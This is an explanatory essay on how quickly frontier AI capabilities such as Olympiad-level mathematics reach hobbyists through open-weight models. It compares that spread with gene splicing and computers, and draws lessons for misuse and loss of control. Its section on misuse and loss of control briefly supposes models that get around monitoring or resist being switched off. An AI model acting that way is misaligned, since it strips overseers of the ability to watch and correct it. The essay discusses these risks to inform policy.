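# How quickly frontier capabilities reach hobbyists, and what that means for keeping AI under control

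## What does it mean for a capability to reach hobbyists?

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Abilities that first appear in those models later appear in others, including some that anyone can download for free. Competition mathematics is an example with well-documented dates.

On 21 July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini Deep Think model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known mathematics contest for school students. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that the model solved five of the six problems within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. The Olympiad's coordinators awarded it 35 points out of 42. Google did not give outsiders a copy of the model, but planned to let some trusted testers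 use it, then paying subscribers.

Just over four months later, on 27 November, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that it too solved five of the six problems. Anybody could download and keep this model, which Willison (2025) described in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* as a 689-gigabyte download under a permissive licence. That is far too big for a gaming computer's memory, so most people who could download the model could not run it at home. In March 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia released a model about a twentieth as large, trained partly on proofs that a large DeepSeek model wrote. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that it scored 35 points on the Olympiad. By then, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had listed models of about this size among those that run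 on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500.

So the skill took four months to reach a public download and eight to reach a machine that a hobbyist might own. Those figures are somewhat uncertain. DeepSeek relied on its own experts for marking, and Nvidia on a former gold medallist, with an AI grader for one problem. Google's solutions had also been online since July. The weights alone are also not enough to reproduce the medal-level result. For each problem, Shao and colleagues started with 64 candidate proofs, had the model check each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks, and then refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Few people could afford to do that at home. Other frontier capabilities did not all arrive with this skill. Nvidia's small model did worse than a rival of similar size on tests of general knowledge and on tasks that require using software tools.

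Google DeepMind is a *frontier developer*, one of the few organisations that train the most capable AI models at a given time. A *hobbyist*, or amateur, is someone who works with a technology using their own resources, outside any company, university or government laboratory. Two companies made the two later models and gave them away, which is how most AI capabilities reach hobbyists.

The companies gave away the *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until a model produces useful answers. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. But the trained weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone who has the file can run the model and change it. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can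 download. A *closed model* stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders use it through an app or a paid connection. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but their developers usually keep back the training data and code, so people who download the weights can run the model but can't recreate it.

### Four levels of access

Bengio and colleagues sort the ways of sharing a model into seven levels, from fully closed to fully open. Four coarser levels are enough for comparing AI with older technologies: using a capability through someone else's service, running it oneself, modifying it, and building it from scratch.

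| Level | Biology | Computing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Take insulin that a company makes with engineered bacteria | File a tax return on a website | Ask a chatbot for a recipe |
| Run | Grow an engineered houseplant that glows | Install a spreadsheet on a home computer | Download a model and ask it for the recipe with the internet off |
| Modify | Add a gene to harmless bacteria with a classroom kit | Rewrite part of an open-source game | Train a downloaded model further on one's own letters, to copy their style |
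| Build | Design a new engineered organism | Design and solder together a working computer | Train a small language model from nothing |

Each level has its own *lag*, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and when another group gets it. For Olympiad mathematics, use came first. Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, mentioned on 17 September that subscribers already had a lightweight version of Deep Think. The lag was therefore under two months, if the lightweight version counts as the same capability. Running came after four months for people with access to large servers and after eight months for people with a good gaming computer.

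Hobbyists could modify a model as soon as they could run it, because one download permits both, although changing the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill. Other technologies often separate the two. Most boxed software of the 1990s ran on a home computer, but buyers didn't get the source code needed to alter it. Some closed developers let customers *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on chosen examples, but customers do this through the developer's service and the developer keeps the weights.

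The ability to build a model takes the longest to reach hobbyists. Training an Olympiad-grade model from scratch still takes a company's budget, so a completed build lag can only be measured on an older model, such as GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI trained in 2019. That training run cost about $43,000, according to a calculation posted by Willison (2026). By January 2026, nanochat, a public project for training small models cheaply, could beat GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training, for about $73. On those numbers the lag was about seven years, though this depends on what counts as private means, since a rich amateur could have found $43,000 in 2019. The $73 also covers only *compute*, or computing power, and not the years of other people's improvements in the training recipe, which is free to use.

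How long AI takes to reach hobbyists therefore depends on which level is meant. For Olympiad mathematics, two months, four months, eight months and "not yet" are all correct answers.

### Months behind and points behind

A *lag* is how far one group trails another in time, while a *capability gap* is the difference between the two groups' best systems at one moment, in points on some test. Published work tends to use "gap" for both.

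In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the programmer yaroslavvb computes the lag as the time between an open-weight model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. In a snapshot from 17 June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which gave it a lag of 3.4 months. The best closed model scored 60, nine points higher.

The two quantities can move separately. Here is an invented case in which the best downloadable model always matches the frontier of six months earlier:

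| Month | Frontier score | Best downloadable score | Lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 6 months | 10 points |
| 12 | 40 | 20 | 6 months | 20 points |
| 18 | 70 | 40 | 6 months | 30 points |

The capability gap triples in a year, although hobbyists wait as long as they did before. When the lag is constant, the gap equals the frontier's progress over the most recent lag period, so faster progress widens it. If the frontier slowed down, the gap would shrink, and someone might mistakenly report that hobbyists were catching up when they were still six months behind.

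Real figures have so far changed less. Epoch AI's general index put open-weight models three months and about seven points behind in October 2025, and four months and eight points behind in the first months of 2026. Points on this index can't be compared with the nine points above. The lag also depends on the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding that these models lag by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

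Which measure to use depends on the question. The lag matters to people who want to fix weaknesses before a capability spreads, because it sets their *preparation time*. This is the time defenders have to act after a capability is found at the frontier and before it is available without safeguards. (A *safeguard* is any measure that stops harmful use of a model, such as training it to refuse.) Preparation time is central to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking skills. The capability gap matters more when both sides have models at the same time, as when a bank with a frontier model faces a thief with a downloaded one.

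Neither number, though, is enough to determine whether a downloadable model is dangerous. Suppose that in the invented case a score of 40 is enough to cause serious damage. By month 18 anyone can download a model that scores 40, and the frontier's move to 70 does little to reduce that danger.

### What a developer gives up on release

The developer of a closed model runs every copy of it, so it can watch for signs of misuse, repair a safeguard that fails, ban a user, or withdraw the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, "these options are lost permanently" for that version, according to AISI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as a one-way step, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back.

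Some partial remedies exist. Bengio and colleagues note that websites that host models can take one down, which is a real obstacle for casual users. Removal doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but has to hope that people switch to it. The safeguards inside the model are weak protection because people who have a copy can train them away, even by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data eroded a model's safety training.

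This is why the number of capable actors matters. While a dangerous ability exists only in closed models, a few organisations decide how it may be used, and a government or a worried colleague knows whom to call. After release, everyone with a copy and the hardware to run it decides separately. Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that each holder of a dangerous model independently has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of doing great harm with it. The chance that at least one of n holders does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is about 0.05 per cent for five holders and about 63 per cent for 10,000.

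The calculation probably overstates how fast the danger grows, because it treats people as identical, and most of those who download a model have neither the skill nor the wish to misuse it. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. That is less reassuring as smaller models catch up, which in the Olympiad case took Nvidia about four months after DeepSeek's release. According to the same framework, a person who strips the safeguards from a model can also pass on the altered copy, so one skilled person can supply a great many unskilled ones.

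Closed models can also be misused. Users still talk them into doing things their developers forbid, and thieves could steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Wide access also has benefits. More researchers can look for flaws, defenders can run models on their own machines, and people in poorer countries can adapt models they could not afford to train. For models too weak to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may well outweigh the added risk.

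### Misuse and loss of control

Keeping AI under control, in the broad sense, means keeping AI systems under human direction, so that they neither act against their overseers nor help people do great harm. The two risks are *misuse*, in which a person wants to cause harm and an AI system helps, and *loss of control*, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues classify misuse under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats them as separate priorities.

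A remedy for one of these dangers can be useless against the other. A perfectly obedient model would never turn on its owner, but it would do whatever a murderous owner asked. A model that refused every harmful request might still, at least in principle, resist being switched off. Several plans for keeping AI under control also rely on having few developers. Whether the spread of model weights undermines such a plan depends partly on which danger the plan addresses.

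Open weights increase the risk of misuse fairly directly, because more people hold the capability and no one can supervise them all. The link to loss of control is much less clear. Tse and colleagues deliberately left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. One of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.ai, publishes open-weight models, so it has a stake in the answer. But the claim is modest, and I know of no measurement that contradicts it.

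Open release could plausibly amplify loss of control, because developers who build on a downloaded model inherit its flaws. Bengio and colleagues say those flaws could include an ability to get around monitoring. The original developer could not force anyone to patch such a flaw, though open weights also let outside researchers search for it. Tse and colleagues plan to add loss of control to their list if evidence emerges that open release amplifies it.

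## How long did gene splicing take to reach amateurs?

Gene splicing took about 32 years to get from university laboratories to a garage, compared with eight months for AI's ability to do Olympiad mathematics to get from Google DeepMind to a computer that a hobbyist might own. Both were powerful new abilities that a few experts had first. The biologists were worried enough about theirs to stop part of their own work in 1974, so their history is relevant to restraint as well as speed.

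Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. Bacteria that take up this DNA will copy it whenever they divide, and they can also produce the protein that an added gene codes for. Drug companies use such bacteria to make human insulin.

### The call to stop

In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated an enzyme that made pieces of DNA much easier to join, and shared it with other laboratories. That autumn Boyer discussed a collaboration with Stanley Cohen of Stanford University at a conference in Honolulu. Within a few months they had joined DNA from two bacterial sources and put it into living bacteria, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson had directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. By mid-1973 Boyer, Cohen and a colleague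 had bacteria copying frog DNA, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010).

Boyer described some of this work at a scientific meeting in June 1973, and the participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Paul Berg of Stanford, who had already put off an experiment after colleagues warned that it might carry genes from a monkey tumour virus into gut bacteria. On 18 July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would splice in DNA from animal viruses. It asked only for careful thought about work with other animal DNA, so a good deal of gene splicing could continue.

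About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that work should go ahead with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk, and that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. Fredrickson reports that four or five people voted against the final statement, including Cohen, who objected to endorsing wording he had not seen. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

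Historians disagree about how long the halt lasted. Fredrickson writes that it ended at Asilomar, after seven months. Peterson writes that experiments resumed only when the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, almost two years after the call. Both may be partly right. The Asilomar terms required both secure facilities, which few universities had, and weakened bacteria, which researchers still had to develop, so not everyone could resume work as soon as it was permitted.

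### Why the halt held

Nobody seems to have counted the laboratories that could splice genes in 1974, but conference lists give a rough idea. The June 1973 meeting drew 143 registrations, only eight of them from private industry. Asilomar had 133 molecular biologists, and the other attendees were journalists and lawyers. Some of these people shared a laboratory and many were not splicing genes, though some who could do the work must not have attended. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, sent his response to Berg's letter to the world's molecular biologists by mailing a few hundred copies of a memorandum. A reasonable guess is that dozens of laboratories could splice genes, not thousands.

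No one had legal power to enforce the halt, but the people best placed to break it supported it. Boyer and Cohen both signed the letter, and Curtiss pledged to drop experiments he had already started. A company that sold the necessary enzymes enclosed a printed notice with at least one order, telling the buyer not to use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain the Medical Research Council, which funded much of the country's molecular biology, in effect banned the work. A scientist who carried on would have been defying colleagues and, in some cases, a supplier or funder.

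Asilomar is only limited evidence that science can regulate itself, although people often cite it as proof, as Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder*. The halt covered two kinds of experiment, and the letter announcing it also proposed a conference for early the next year. Even so, James Watson, who had helped to launch the halt, was calling for its end by the second day of Asilomar. On the evening before the vote, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that courts could hold them liable for accidents and that the Department of Labor might regulate their laboratories. According to Fredrickson, this made them more determined to settle the matter themselves.

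An earlier agreement within the same profession had been less successful. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had worried about sharing some hybrid viruses, and the NIH came to require outside scientists to sign an agreement on precautions before receiving them. A number of those who signed broke it. They had signed privately, one laboratory at a time, whereas the 1974 halt was public and everyone in the field knew its terms. This may explain why the halt was more successful, although two cases are too few to be sure.

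### Whom the 1976 guidelines left out

The NIH had no regulatory power, so its guidelines applied only to its own staff and to holders of its grants and contracts. They did not cover privately funded companies or people using their own savings. Congress considered several bills to close this gap but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), adopted its own ordinance in February 1977, and by 1981 five cities and two states had local rules. The US health secretary also told the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve gene-spliced products only if their makers had followed the guidelines. That gave drug companies a reason to comply, but it would not have affected a hobbyist with no product to sell.

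Meanwhile the fears had faded. A workshop in June 1977 concluded that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria could not start an epidemic, even with foreign DNA in it. The NIH relaxed some precautions in December 1978, and from January 1980 it allowed most experiments under the lowest level of containment, according to Peterson. The NIH also set up a voluntary scheme for laboratories it did not fund.

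Amateurs were outside the rules from the beginning, but for decades this made no practical difference because hardly any amateurs could do the work. The rules also don't explain why amateurs took so long to start, since the best-known early garage laboratory appeared 25 years after the rules were relaxed in 1980. Gene splicing spread slowly enough that the authorities had time to write guidelines within three years of the first experiments and loosen them well before beginners could do it. A three-year process for AI that began with Google's Olympiad result in July 2025 would finish in July 2028, more than two years after the same skill reached gaming computers.

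### From the classroom to the garage

Jackson, Sumner and colleagues (2019), in *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology*, traced 22 laboratory techniques from invention to wide use. They estimated when each technique needed no more training than school biology, and when it became cheap enough to do without an established laboratory. In their judgement, gene splicing, which they call molecular cloning and date to 1973, reached the first point in 1986 and the second in 1988. They treated the teaching of a technique as evidence that people with few resources could perform it. They also date the first university laboratory class in gene splicing to 1986, but the first school kits are harder to date.

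An organised amateur movement took another 20 years to appear. In January 2003 MIT ran a student course that grew into iGEM, the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, in which student teams design organisms with new abilities. The teams are not hobbyists in the sense used here, because universities supply their laboratories and supervision, but the contest helped produce the amateur movement. Mackenzie Cowell, a founder of the DIYbio group, had worked for iGEM.

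In May 2005 Rob Carlson, a physicist then at the University of Washington, told readers of *Wired* that they could buy a basic set of instruments on eBay for $1,000. "The era of garage biology is upon us," Carlson (2005) wrote in *Splice It Yourself*. He set up a laboratory in his own garage that year. Only his premises and budget were amateur, because he had learned molecular biology at an institute run by Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers of Asilomar, as Ledford (2010) reports in *Life Hackers*.

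Carlson's project, a method for measuring small amounts of protein in single cells, involved expenses that the $1,000 left out. He decided to pay a company to make a protein he had redesigned, at a price of about $3,000 for an impure batch or $50,000 for a pure one. He bought the impure batch, but it wasn't pure enough, and the project stalled. He also had trouble persuading suppliers to deliver to a home address, and in 2009 he moved to a small commercial space.

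About 25 people came to the first DIYbio meeting, in a pub near MIT in May 2008. That December, New Scientist's *Rise of the garage genome hackers* (2008) described a laboratory in a Cambridge closet of less than one square metre, with a $59 DNA-copying machine from eBay. By October 2010 the DIYbio mailing list had more than 2,000 subscribers, though Jason Bobe, a co-founder of the group, put amateur work at the level of a seventh- or eighth-grade class, where pupils are about 13. The first US community lab, a shared laboratory that the public can join, opened in Brooklyn in 2010, and another followed in Sunnyvale, California, according to *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013).

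As with AI, the lag depends on the level of access, and here also on what counts as arrival:

| Level | What people outside the profession could do | Year | Lag from 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Take insulin from engineered bacteria | 1982 | 9 years |
| Run | Keep an engineered fish that glows, on sale as a pet | 2003 | 30 years |
| Modify | Splice a gene with school biology and no established laboratory, as Jackson and colleagues judge it | 1988 | 15 years |
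| Modify | Set up a garage laboratory, with professional training | 2005 | 32 years |
| Modify | Join a community lab, without professional training | 2010 | 37 years |
| Build | Design an organism in a university team | 2003 | 30 years |
| Build | Design an organism as a hobbyist | Still rare in 2013 | About 40 years or more |

The last row is the least certain. Grushkin and colleagues surveyed DIY biologists in 2013 and found that 45 per cent had put a gene into bacteria within the past two years, but only 13 per cent had synthesised one, which the researchers call a first step in basic bioengineering.

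The three figures for modifying are the most informative. In theory, a person with school biology and a modest budget could have spliced genes at home in 1988, but Carlson's garage lab came 17 years later and the Brooklyn lab 22 years later. The ratings may be too generous, since someone working alone with second-hand equipment can still fail at a technique that students manage under a teacher's supervision. A reply to Jackson and colleagues in the same journal made a related objection in its title, *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability* (2021). Amateurs may be able to learn a dangerous skill years before any of them do, so the fact that none are using it is weak evidence that they can't.

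### Why CRISPR was faster

CRISPR is a tool for changing an organism's existing genes at a chosen place. Researchers introduced it as an editing tool in 2012, and by about 2016 amateurs could order CRISPR kits by post. For Scientific American's *Mail-Order CRISPR Kits Allow Absolutely Anyone to Hack DNA*, a journalist who was neither a scientist nor a hobbyist tried editing bacteria in a San Francisco apartment kitchen.

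Four years looks astonishing beside 32 or 37, but the comparison sets the sale of a kit against the birth of a movement. Jackson and colleagues applied the same tests to both techniques:

| Milestone | Gene splicing (from 1973) | CRISPR (from 2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Materials or equipment on sale | 2 years | 1 year |
| A biology degree is enough | 2 years | 3 years |
| University laboratory class | 13 years | 3 years |
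| School biology is enough | 13 years | 4 years |
| No established laboratory needed | 15 years | 4 years |
| Companies do the work for a fee | 23 years | 2 years |

Measured this way, CRISPR reached beginners three to four times as fast as gene splicing did. It reached people with a biology degree no faster, as they could do gene splicing within two years of its invention. Almost all the time saved was in spreading from trained people to untrained ones, and in the growth of companies that would do the work for a customer.

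CRISPR reached amateurs faster partly because, by the time it arrived in 2012, they already had a mailing list, shared laboratories and a market in used instruments. In 2010 Ledford put the cost of a home laboratory at between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. A hobbyist who could put a gene into bacteria had much of what a simple CRISPR experiment needed, whereas an amateur who wanted to splice genes in 1975 had to start from nothing.

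The tool itself also mattered, since some techniques are much easier to pass on than others. In the same study, the researchers found no evidence that either of two older gene-editing methods, zinc-finger nucleases (2001) and TALENs (2010), had come within a beginner's reach. TALENs are only two years older than CRISPR, so the state of the amateur scene can hardly explain the difference. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that dates from 1985, passed the cost test in three years and the skill test in six, long before DIYbio existed.

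That is a reason to be cautious about the study's forecast. Jackson and colleagues fitted a curve to their 22 histories and predicted that a technique new in 2030 would reach people with little skill or money in under three and a half years. They acknowledge that they could include recent techniques only if those had spread quickly, but consider this a minor limitation because the trend holds over the whole period. The limitation looks more serious for the most recent techniques. A study published in 2019 could not include a 15-year lag for anything invented after 2004, so the curve leaves out techniques from those years that spread slowly. The four-year lag for CRISPR was measured, but the claim that lags in general are shrinking at a known rate is much less secure.

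### What forecasters expected

Afflictor's *A Technology Subculture Could Grow Around DNA* reprints an extract from Michael Schrage's 1988 *Washington Post* article "Playing God in Your Basement". In it, Lynn Klotz, a director of a recombinant DNA company, saw parallels with the microprocessor in ease of use and falling costs. The sociologist Everett Rogers thought a subculture could form around DNA as one had around silicon, and that the biotechnology industry was about where the computer industry had been in 1975. That year, hobbyists in California founded the Homebrew Computer Club, whose members included the founders of Apple, as Riddell (2006) recalls in *Tweaking Genes in the Basement*.

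Personal computers had sold in the millions in the 13 years between that club and Schrage's 1988 article. At the same pace, home gene splicing would have been a mass market by 2001. Instead, 25 people met in a pub in 2008, and that September the Boston Globe reported that Cowell still hoped DIYbio would become biology's Homebrew Club. Rogers's more modest forecast of a subculture came true about 20 years later. Klotz also had a point about ease and cost, because gene splicing passed Jackson and colleagues' cost test in 1988. But ease and low cost didn't give people a reason to want the technique at home. In 2010, sceptics in Ledford's article likewise said that nobody needs a DNA-copying machine in the house. The Harvard geneticist George Church replied that people had once said this about computers.

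Carlson's own forecast was more careful. In *The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies*, a 2003 paper in *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, he plotted the falling cost of reading and making DNA and the rising speed of laboratory work. Others named the plots "Carlson curves" and treated them as biology's version of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. In *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology* (2005), he objected that he had meant to give a sense of how productivity was improving, not a quantitative prediction. In *Diffusion of New Technologies* (2011), he guessed that technologies were spreading faster but admitted that the data were too thin to say anything concrete.

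Carlson was right that prices would fall. By 2013 amateurs had designed a DNA-copying machine that cost $600 as a kit, against more than $2,000 for a professional model. But cheap DNA did not prevent delays in his own project, which in 2010 was waiting for a batch of protein that was more than a month late. He told Ledford that hiring an experienced biochemist for a year or two would probably have cost the same and been faster.

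## How long did computers take to reach hobbyists, and did limits on powerful ones hold?

Klotz and Rogers expected home biology to develop as computers had, but computers had also been slow to reach hobbyists. Amateurs could first buy their own computer in 1975, about 24 years after companies delivered the first commercial machines. The equivalent gap for gene splicing was 32 years. The US government also spent decades trying to keep fast computers and strong encryption from reaching certain foreign users, and both efforts relied on there being few suppliers.

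### From the first machines to the Altair

In June 1948 engineers at Manchester University ran the first program held in a computer's own electronic memory. Nearly all computers since have stored their programs this way. Room-sized commercial machines followed in 1951, when Ferranti delivered one to the same university and Remington Rand completed its UNIVAC for the US Census Bureau. Over the next two decades prices fell far enough that a laboratory could afford a small computer, but a family still could not.

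The microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on a single chip, changed this. Intel began selling the first commercial one in November 1971. In January 1975 the magazine *Popular Electronics* put the Altair 8800 on its cover. The Altair was a kit that a small New Mexico company had designed around a later Intel chip and sold for about $400. Once soldered together, it was a box with switches and lights on the front, no screen or keyboard, and enough memory for 256 characters. The Homebrew Computer Club first met that March, with an Altair on show. In 1977 people could buy an Apple II, a Commodore PET or a Tandy TRS-80 ready-made.

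Hobbyists waited 20 years for the microprocessor and then only about three more for a computer. Computers took much longer to reach the general public. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* puts personal computer sales at 20 million in 1990 and estimates that personal computers took 30 years to reach half of households.

| Level | What an amateur could do | Year | Lag from 1951 |
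|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Type at a public terminal in a Berkeley record shop | 1973 | 22 years |
| Run and modify | Buy a computer as a kit and program it | 1975 | 24 years |
| Run and modify | Buy a ready-made home computer | 1977 | 26 years |
| Build | Assemble a computer at home from surplus parts, with an engineer's training | 1966 | 15 years |
| Build | Make a modern processor chip | Not yet | More than 70 years |

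For a few people, building came first, the reverse of the order in AI. Jim Sutherland, an engineer at Westinghouse, had a computer running in his family's home in 1966, nine years before the Altair. Like Carlson, he was a professional working at home. He could build the computer because it was assembled from parts he could get.

### Making the chips

Almost no hobbyists have made their own computer chips, although companies made the first integrated circuits around 1960. The best-known exception is Sam Zeloof, who later co-founded a chip company. As a teenager, he filled his parents' garage in New Jersey with second-hand equipment, and in 2018 he made a chip with six transistors. In 2021 he made one with 100, using a process similar to Intel's of the early 1970s, about 50 years before. That chip was a grid of transistors for testing the process, not a processor, and commercial chips by then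 had tens of billions of transistors.

Governments were in much the same position as hobbyists. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study of computer exports, described how Russia, China and India were building fast computers out of Western chips. India's Param 8600, which attracted much attention in 1992, combined 64 processors of a kind anyone could order. Only the mass market for personal computers and workstations (powerful desktop machines for engineers) could repay the billions of dollars it cost to develop and manufacture a new processor.

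Hobbyists became able to own and program computers, but chip-making stayed with a few companies, and hobbyists have always depended on them. The companies had little reason to withhold chips from hobbyists, since people who wanted computers at home were a growing part of their market.

### How long until a home machine matched a supercomputer?

The Altair was less powerful than a 1975 supercomputer. A second kind of lag is the number of years before a home machine reaches a given level of performance.

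On one set of tests, PCs took 18 years to match the Cray-1 supercomputer, which Cray Research first delivered in 1976. Longbottom, who tested computers for the British government and had worked on the Cray-1, compared it with later machines in *Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets*, using 24 short pieces of scientific code from a US weapons laboratory. The Cray-1 averaged 11.9 million calculations a second, and the first PC to match that was a 100-megahertz Pentium from 1994. The lag is 16 years if measured from 1978, the date Longbottom uses, when a Cray-1 cost $7 million.

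The average leaves out large differences between tasks. The Cray ran its best piece of code at 82 million calculations a second and its worst at 1.2 million, because its design favoured long, regular lists of numbers. The home computer took longer to catch up on work that suited the Cray. The first Raspberry Pi, a $70 hobbyist's computer of 2012, was 4.6 times as fast as the Cray on average but only 1.6 times as fast at solving a set of linear equations.

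A later starting point gives a similar answer. The fastest computer on the first TOP500 list of supercomputers, in June 1993, was a 1,024-processor machine at Los Alamos that did 59.7 billion calculations a second. Meuer and Gietl's *Supercomputers* (2012) gives a figure of 70 billion for a powerful notebook computer at the beginning of 2012. Notebooks had become six times as fast in four years, so at that rate they would have passed the 1993 machine a few months earlier, after about 18 years. A slide in Meuer's *The TOP500 Project* (2008) marks spans of six to eight and eight to ten years beside the performance curves. The spans are not labelled, but they would fit the time a machine takes to fall from first place to 500th and the time after that until a notebook matches it, for a total of 14 to 18 years.

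Both 18-year figures are for fairly expensive home machines. Cheaper devices took longer to catch up. Meuer and Gietl estimate that the $500 iPad 2 of 2011 had only two-thirds of the speed of the $22 million Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1986. Supercomputers also kept improving, and in June 2012 the fastest was about 233,000 times as fast as that powerful notebook.

A lag of 16 to 18 years is much longer than the eight months for Olympiad mathematics, but the two are not quite the same kind of thing, because speed is only one ingredient of a capability. The owner of a fast Pentium had none of the other ingredients that, say, a weapons laboratory had. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) pointed out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for the US Congress, that simulating a nuclear explosion also takes software and data from real tests, which governments guard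 closely. A downloaded AI model already contains far more of the skill it needs.

### What happened when amateurs misused them

In the summer of 1983, the FBI traced a series of computer break-ins to a group of young men in Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s, after the local area code. They had used home computers and telephone lines to break into dozens of poorly protected systems, including one at Los Alamos and one at a New York cancer hospital. Most of them escaped prosecution, partly because no federal law directly covered what they had done. A 17-year-old member testified to Congress that September. Congress passed its first computer-crime law in 1984 and a broader one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in 1986.

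In a similar case in Britain, two computer enthusiasts got into Prestel, an early online service, and reached Prince Philip's mailbox. Prosecutors charged them under a forgery law, but the courts threw out the convictions, and Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990.

A graduate student, rather than a hobbyist, caused the best-known incident of the decade. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris of Cornell University released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. It copied itself far more often than he had intended and brought thousands of computers to a standstill. The usual rough estimate is 6,000, perhaps a tenth of the network. A court convicted him under the 1986 Act and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. Within weeks of the program's release, the Pentagon's research agency set up a team at Carnegie Mellon University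 to coordinate the response to future incidents. Other countries and companies later copied the idea.

None of these measures restricted who could own a computer or a modem. Judges sometimes barred convicted hackers from using computers for a few years, but only as individuals and after a crime. By 1983 it was probably too late to restrict ownership, because millions of computers were already in homes and most owners used them harmlessly, for things like games. Legislators could also rely on punishing misuse afterwards because victims could recover. A cancer hospital could repair its records, and a university could restart its network. That approach would be much less attractive for irreversible harm.

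### Limits on exporting fast computers

The US limits on fast computers were meant to keep the machines from the Soviet Union, and later from other governments that might use them for weapons or code-breaking. They never stopped an American hobbyist from buying anything, but they are the longest trial so far of a limit on computing power.

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee to coordinate controls on sales to the Eastern bloc. Until the mid-1980s almost any computer sale to a communist country needed US government approval. Personal computers made this requirement unworkable, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted it for the first wave of them, including the IBM PC-XT. The United States made a separate agreement on supercomputers in 1984 with Japan, the only other serious supplier. At first the two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest models.

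A list by name could not keep up with new models, so officials moved to a number. In December 1988 the Commerce Department proposed to define a supercomputer as anything that exceeded the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, by then a 12-year-old machine. From 1991 the unit was MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, which officials calculated from a machine's hardware without running any program on it. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had by then already judged that progress made fixed thresholds obsolete. What followed bears this out:

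| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Any "supercomputer", by agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999, announced | 12,300 | The same group (6,500 for military buyers) |
| August 2000, announced | 28,000 | The same group |
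| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same group |
| January 2002, announced | 190,000 | The same group |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in under 11 years, doubling about every 13 months. The rows are not strictly comparable, since the later figures are for one group of countries, but the threshold clearly rose because widely sold computers kept reaching it. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee complained that the company's desktop products now counted as supercomputers. In 1999 Apple made a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded a new desktop computer, because it was fast enough to fall under the rules. The last increase in the table let through a popular server with 32 processors. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, four to eight times the supercomputer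 threshold of ten years before.

### A test for whether a limit can hold

Goodman and colleagues wrote their study for the Commerce and Defense departments, which wanted to know where to set the threshold next. They argued that a limit makes sense only if important military uses require computers faster than the limit, hostile countries have the skill to pursue those uses, and the computers have features that make control possible.

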